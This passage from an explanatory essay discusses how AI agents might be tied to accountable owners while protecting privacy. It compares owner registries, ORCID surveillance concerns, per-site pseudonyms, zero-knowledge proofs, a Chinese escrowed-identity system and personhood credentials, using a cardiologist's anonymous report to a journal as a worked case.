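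Several registries of owners, with common minimum checks, seem most practical. GLEIF already has a list of companies and Estonia has a list of its residents, so neither would have to spend nine years building one. Operators could issue identifiers for versions and copies of their agents under the owner's entry, and keep the logs that link them. Payment networks and large websites could start by requiring an owner's entry for the riskiest transactions, where an honest operator has the most to gain from being identifiable.

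## What does identifying an agent reveal about the people behind it?

A registry of owners would help people find whoever is responsible for an agent. It could also help companies, employers and governments follow what that person does. Some researchers have long worried that ORCID could be used to follow them in the same way.

### ORCID as a way to monitor staff

For *Resistance and collaboration within the panoptivarsity* (2024), Houghton and Foster interviewed ten academics and five librarians at Ireland's technological universities. The librarians were very positive about ORCID and even argued for making it compulsory. Most of the academics were suspicious of it or resigned to it, and their concerns included employer surveillance. In a companion survey, *Resistance and power in Irish Higher Education* (2024), many lecturers were unsure what ORCID was for and had registered only because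 of outside pressure.

Fifteen interviews can show what people worry about, but not how common the worry is. In Stephen Porter's American survey, few professors without an iD gave privacy as the reason. Porter put that question only to professors without one, so the survey missed anyone who disliked ORCID but registered under pressure, as some Irish lecturers did. Privacy concerns probably stop few people from registering, but more people may have them.

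The objection to compulsory iDs is partly one of principle. Teixeira da Silva (2020), in *ORCID*, argues that journals infringe authors' rights when they require an iD, because an editor who doubts an author's identity can ask them for proof without making everyone register. Teixeira da Silva has no iD and has often had to publish in journals that do not require one. Such requirements restrict where someone can publish, but only mildly as long as plenty of journals do not impose them.

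ORCID's answer is that researchers control what others see. They can make each item in a record visible to everyone, to organisations and people they trust, or only to themselves. There are some exceptions:

- The iD itself is always public.
- An organisation can always see the information that it added.
- Public items go into ORCID's annual data file, so hiding an item later does not remove it from earlier copies.

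Many researchers use the strictest privacy setting, according to the University of Pittsburgh's health sciences library. Their records then show strangers no information, so the records are also useless for finding collaborators.

These settings protect researchers from strangers better than from employers, who can pressure staff to share their records. But employers have little need for ORCID to monitor staff. Times Higher Education's *Universities’ over-monitoring culture is a threat to academic freedom* describes how universities rank individual academics by output, citations and h-index using SciVal, an Elsevier product based on Scopus data. The University of Liverpool used citations in a redundancy process in 2021. An academic without an iD would still have a Scopus profile, which might include someone else's papers. The evidence that universities monitor academics is therefore much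 stronger than the evidence that ORCID has made it worse.

Governments are a more serious worry. In *ORCID*, a discussion on a linguistics mailing list, one scholar cited Turkey, Hungary and Poland as reasons to be wary of tracking researchers closely. Another replied that journals already collect more information than ORCID does, and that publications are public anyway. The reply is convincing for publications, but the second scholar conceded that peer reviewers might be different, since they often expect to stay anonymous.

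### What an agent's activity gives away

An agent's activity is mostly private. Suppose Maria Silva, the cardiologist, uses one agent for everything, and it presents the same identifier to every site. A publisher's site records which papers it reads, a pharmacy records what it buys, a job site records its searches and a writing service stores its drafts. Each site has only part of the agent's history. If the sites pool their records, or if thieves steal and combine them, the identifier shows which records belong to the same agent. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) calls an identifier that people reuse in this way a "persistent join key".

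The combined record can identify Silva even if no site has her name. Suppose it shows that the agent's user is a cardiologist in a city with 60 of them, takes a train to a particular town every Thursday, and buys a particular medicine. If one in ten of those cardiologists makes that trip, six people are left. If one in six of those buys the medicine, the record probably describes one person.

Web tracking already allows much of this, but an agent can reveal more because its user tells it what she wants. Flanagan compares visiting several airlines' websites with asking an agent for a flight that suits the user's medical condition, fits her budget and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. If the agent passes on the whole request, the airline learns about her health, her budget and her job search.

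Records of delegation can expose people too. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposal to extend a common sign-in standard to agents, warns that chains of delegation reveal which users are connected to which agents, and may expose how an organisation works. For example, the tool that converts Silva's figures would receive her signature at the start of the chain, although it needs only confirmation that somebody with authority approved the job.

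Lasting identifiers for agents are already in use. In July 2026, 王 and 夏 (2026), in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*, reported that China had issued more than 2,000 unique, traceable codes to agents in important industries. The national standards behind the codes are non-binding guidance. Such a code reveals little about any individual when the agent belongs to a factory, but it could reveal a great deal if attached to a personal agent.

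### Does the website need to identify the agent?

Flanagan also asks what identifying agents means for the people they serve. Some reasons for identifying agents benefit those people, such as settling who pays for a mistake, but others may not. For example, some companies have a commercial reason to detect an agent that compares prices and completes a purchase without its user seeing an advertisement, because it threatens their income.

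Many tasks need much less information than a lasting identifier provides:

| Task | What the site needs to know | What it could learn from a lasting identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a free article | That the agent is not overloading the site | The user's other reading |
| Buying restricted medicine | That the buyer has paid and has a prescription | Purchases elsewhere |
| Booking a hotel | That someone will pay | Past trips and who went on them |
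| Submitting a paper | Who answers for it | Searches and earlier drafts |

Only the last task clearly requires a name, and Silva would put hers on the paper anyway. The journal could identify her without identifying every other agent she uses.

### A different identifier for each site

One solution is to give each site a different identifier for the same user. Silva's software could combine a secret number with the site's address and hash the result. The pharmacy would see the same identifier whenever her agent returned, but the job site would see a different one. Nobody could calculate one from the other without the secret.

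Using a separate identifier at each site prevents sites from linking a user's activity by identifier alone. Sites can still match a delivery address, a payment card or an email address, and *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* warns that AI makes it easier to link even separate identifiers to a permanent one. Separate identifiers also mean that a good reputation at one site doesn't help the user at another.

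### Proving one fact

Silva could also use a credential that lets her disclose one fact and hide the rest. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) gives the standard example, proving that you are over 18 without revealing your date of birth. The usual method is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

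A toy version shows how this is possible. Silva's secret number is 7. Dividing 2⁷ by 23 leaves a remainder of 13, which is her public number. Her software can prove that it has the secret as follows:

1. It picks a random number, 5, divides 2⁵ by 23 and sends the journal the remainder, 9.
2. The journal sends back a random challenge, 3.
3. The software multiplies the challenge by the secret and adds 5, which gives 26. It divides this by 11 and sends the remainder, 4. (It uses 11 because the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.)
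4. The journal calculates 2⁴, which is 16. It then calculates 9 × 13³ and divides by 23, which also leaves 16, so it accepts the proof.

The journal learns nothing new about the secret from the exchange, because it could have invented an equally good set of numbers by choosing the challenge and the answer first, then working out the first message from them. A cheat has to send the first message before seeing the challenge, so they can do this only by guessing the challenge. Real systems use numbers so large that guessing is hopeless and nobody can work out the secret from the public number.

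More complicated proofs can show, for example, that a hospital signed a credential for a person and that the credential has not expired. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) describes a prototype that links an agent's principal, its request and the rules that apply, without revealing private details.

The mathematics can't stop a site from asking for too much. If every shop demands a name, Silva must give hers or go without. A fact can also come close to identifying someone, since "a cardiologist at this hospital" may describe only three people. And an agent that makes thousands of requests can't ask Silva each time what to disclose, so she would have to set rules in advance.

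### Names that only a legal authority can obtain

Another approach is to let a third party hold the user's name and release it only on a legal order. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese system that some of them helped to build. In July it was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026, and they had no results from public use to report. It divides the link between an agent and its owner between two government bodies:

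1. The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity, including their face, and gives the State Information Center a reference number without the name.
2. The Center links this number to the public key of the person's agent and issues a credential stating that a verified person stands behind the agent.
3. The agent proves to websites that it has such a credential, and the websites keep a record.
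4. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority orders the Center to hand over the reference number, and then orders the ministry to turn the number into a name.

Websites never have the name of the person behind an agent, so they can't sell or leak it. A thief who broke into only one of the two bodies would get either the names or the agents, but couldn't match them. But the agent's public address is the same on every website, so websites can still combine their records of what it does.

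The separation also gives little protection against the state, which can compel both bodies, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They add that no technical control blocks an improper order, that the system does not notify the person, and that no single body can currently combine the two sets of logs to check for abuse.

An alternative is to divide a decryption key among several organisations, so that, for example, any three of five must cooperate to reveal a name. He and colleagues accept that this would do more to prevent abuse, although a government might appoint all five.

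They would choose a system based on whether people have more to fear from companies or from the state. They recommend against government-held identities wherever courts cannot restrain the authorities, but decline to say whether China's courts can, which is the most important question about their own system.

### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that shows only that its holder is a real person. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and the holder must use a different pseudonym at each site. Nobody must be able to trace these pseudonyms or link them to each other, even if the sites and the issuer work together.

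The credential always produces the same pseudonym at the same site, so a forum could allow one account per person and keep out people it had banned without learning who they were. This would limit Sybil attacks, since a person with a thousand agents would still have only one pseudonym per site.

Adler and colleagues identify four areas that need care: fair access, free expression, the power of issuers and websites, and resistance to attack and error. Fair access matters because people without the right documents could be shut out of much of the internet, similar to how strict checks exclude researchers without an institution.

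Few deployments come close to the proposal. Adler and colleagues cite British Columbia's Person Credential as an existing example, and note that privacy advocates criticized a Chinese plan to link online activity to legal identities. The rules for China's national identity service took effect in July 2025. According to He and colleagues, its anonymous mode gives each site a different reference number instead of a name, which resembles a personhood credential. But the ministry can turn every number back into a name, so the service fails the second requirement.

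### An anonymous report to a journal

Suppose Silva notices impossible numbers in a paper by a senior colleague at her hospital. She wants her agent to report them to the journal without revealing her name, but the journal receives hundreds of automated complaints and reads only those that an accountable person vouches for.

A personhood credential alone would not be enough. It would show that a person was involved, but by design nobody could find her if the report turned out to be malicious. The journal could combine several of the methods above:

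1. An issuer checks Silva's passport, confirms that she has no other credential and gives her one.
2. Silva authorises her agent to send one report to this journal by Friday. The agent uses a new key that it has not used anywhere else.
3. Her software creates her pseudonym for this journal. It also encrypts her name so that any three of five independent organisations can reveal it together.
4. The agent sends the report with a zero-knowledge proof that a credential holder authorised it, that the pseudonym is the right one for that holder, and that the encrypted name is the one the issuer checked. Without the last part, Silva could have encrypted a false name.
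5. The journal checks the proof and its list of banned pseudonyms, then reads the report.

The journal now knows that one real person sent the report, that it has not banned her and that others can identify her if necessary, but not her name, her employer or whether she is a cardiologist. She could also prove that she is a doctor, but every extra fact would make it easier for her colleague to guess who complained. The report might also reveal who she is if it mentions something only a few people at the hospital could know.

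Silva has to trust that three of the five organisations will not reveal her name improperly. She cannot be accountable without this risk, because any method that lets an investigator find her can also be misused.

### What investigators lose

Suppose the report is false, and a rival of the accused author sent it. If the journal had known the sender's name, it could have checked for a conflict of interest before acting. Instead, it has to persuade three organisations to reveal the name. In the Chinese system it would have to go through a legal authority, and an accusation that breaks a journal's rules may not break any law. The accused author would have the same problem, and might not be able to afford a court case.

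Using a different pseudonym at each journal also makes patterns across journals harder to see. If somebody sends one false report to each of 40 journals, every editor sees a single complaint from an unfamiliar pseudonym. Springer Nature exposed a paper mill's invented researchers by asking their supposed employers, but editors can't make that check when a pseudonym hides the employer. A publisher could give each person one pseudonym for all its journals, which would link the 40 reports but also link a reviewer's honest work across those journals.

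Revealing the name behind an agent doesn't always identify the person responsible, because a fraudster can pay someone else to pass the identity check. He and colleagues expect a market in verified accounts to develop, as it has under other real-name systems. In their system, a person who passes the check once can register any number of agents, so a fraudster could run many agents through one paid stand-in.

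With a personhood credential, the journal can recognise a person by their pseudonym and ban it, and the same person can't return with a new agent unless they borrow another person's credential. If Silva loses her phone, her replacement credential has to produce the same pseudonyms, or anyone could escape a ban by reporting a lost phone.

In the Chinese system, websites see an agent's address but no pseudonym for its owner, so a banned owner can register another agent and return. The State Information Center can block all of a person's agents at once, but only when an authorised government agency formally asks it to. He and colleagues have not settled which agencies may ask or how the owner could appeal. A journal that wanted to keep out one dishonest reviewer would therefore have to rely on the government, which could use the same power to shut down a critic's agents.
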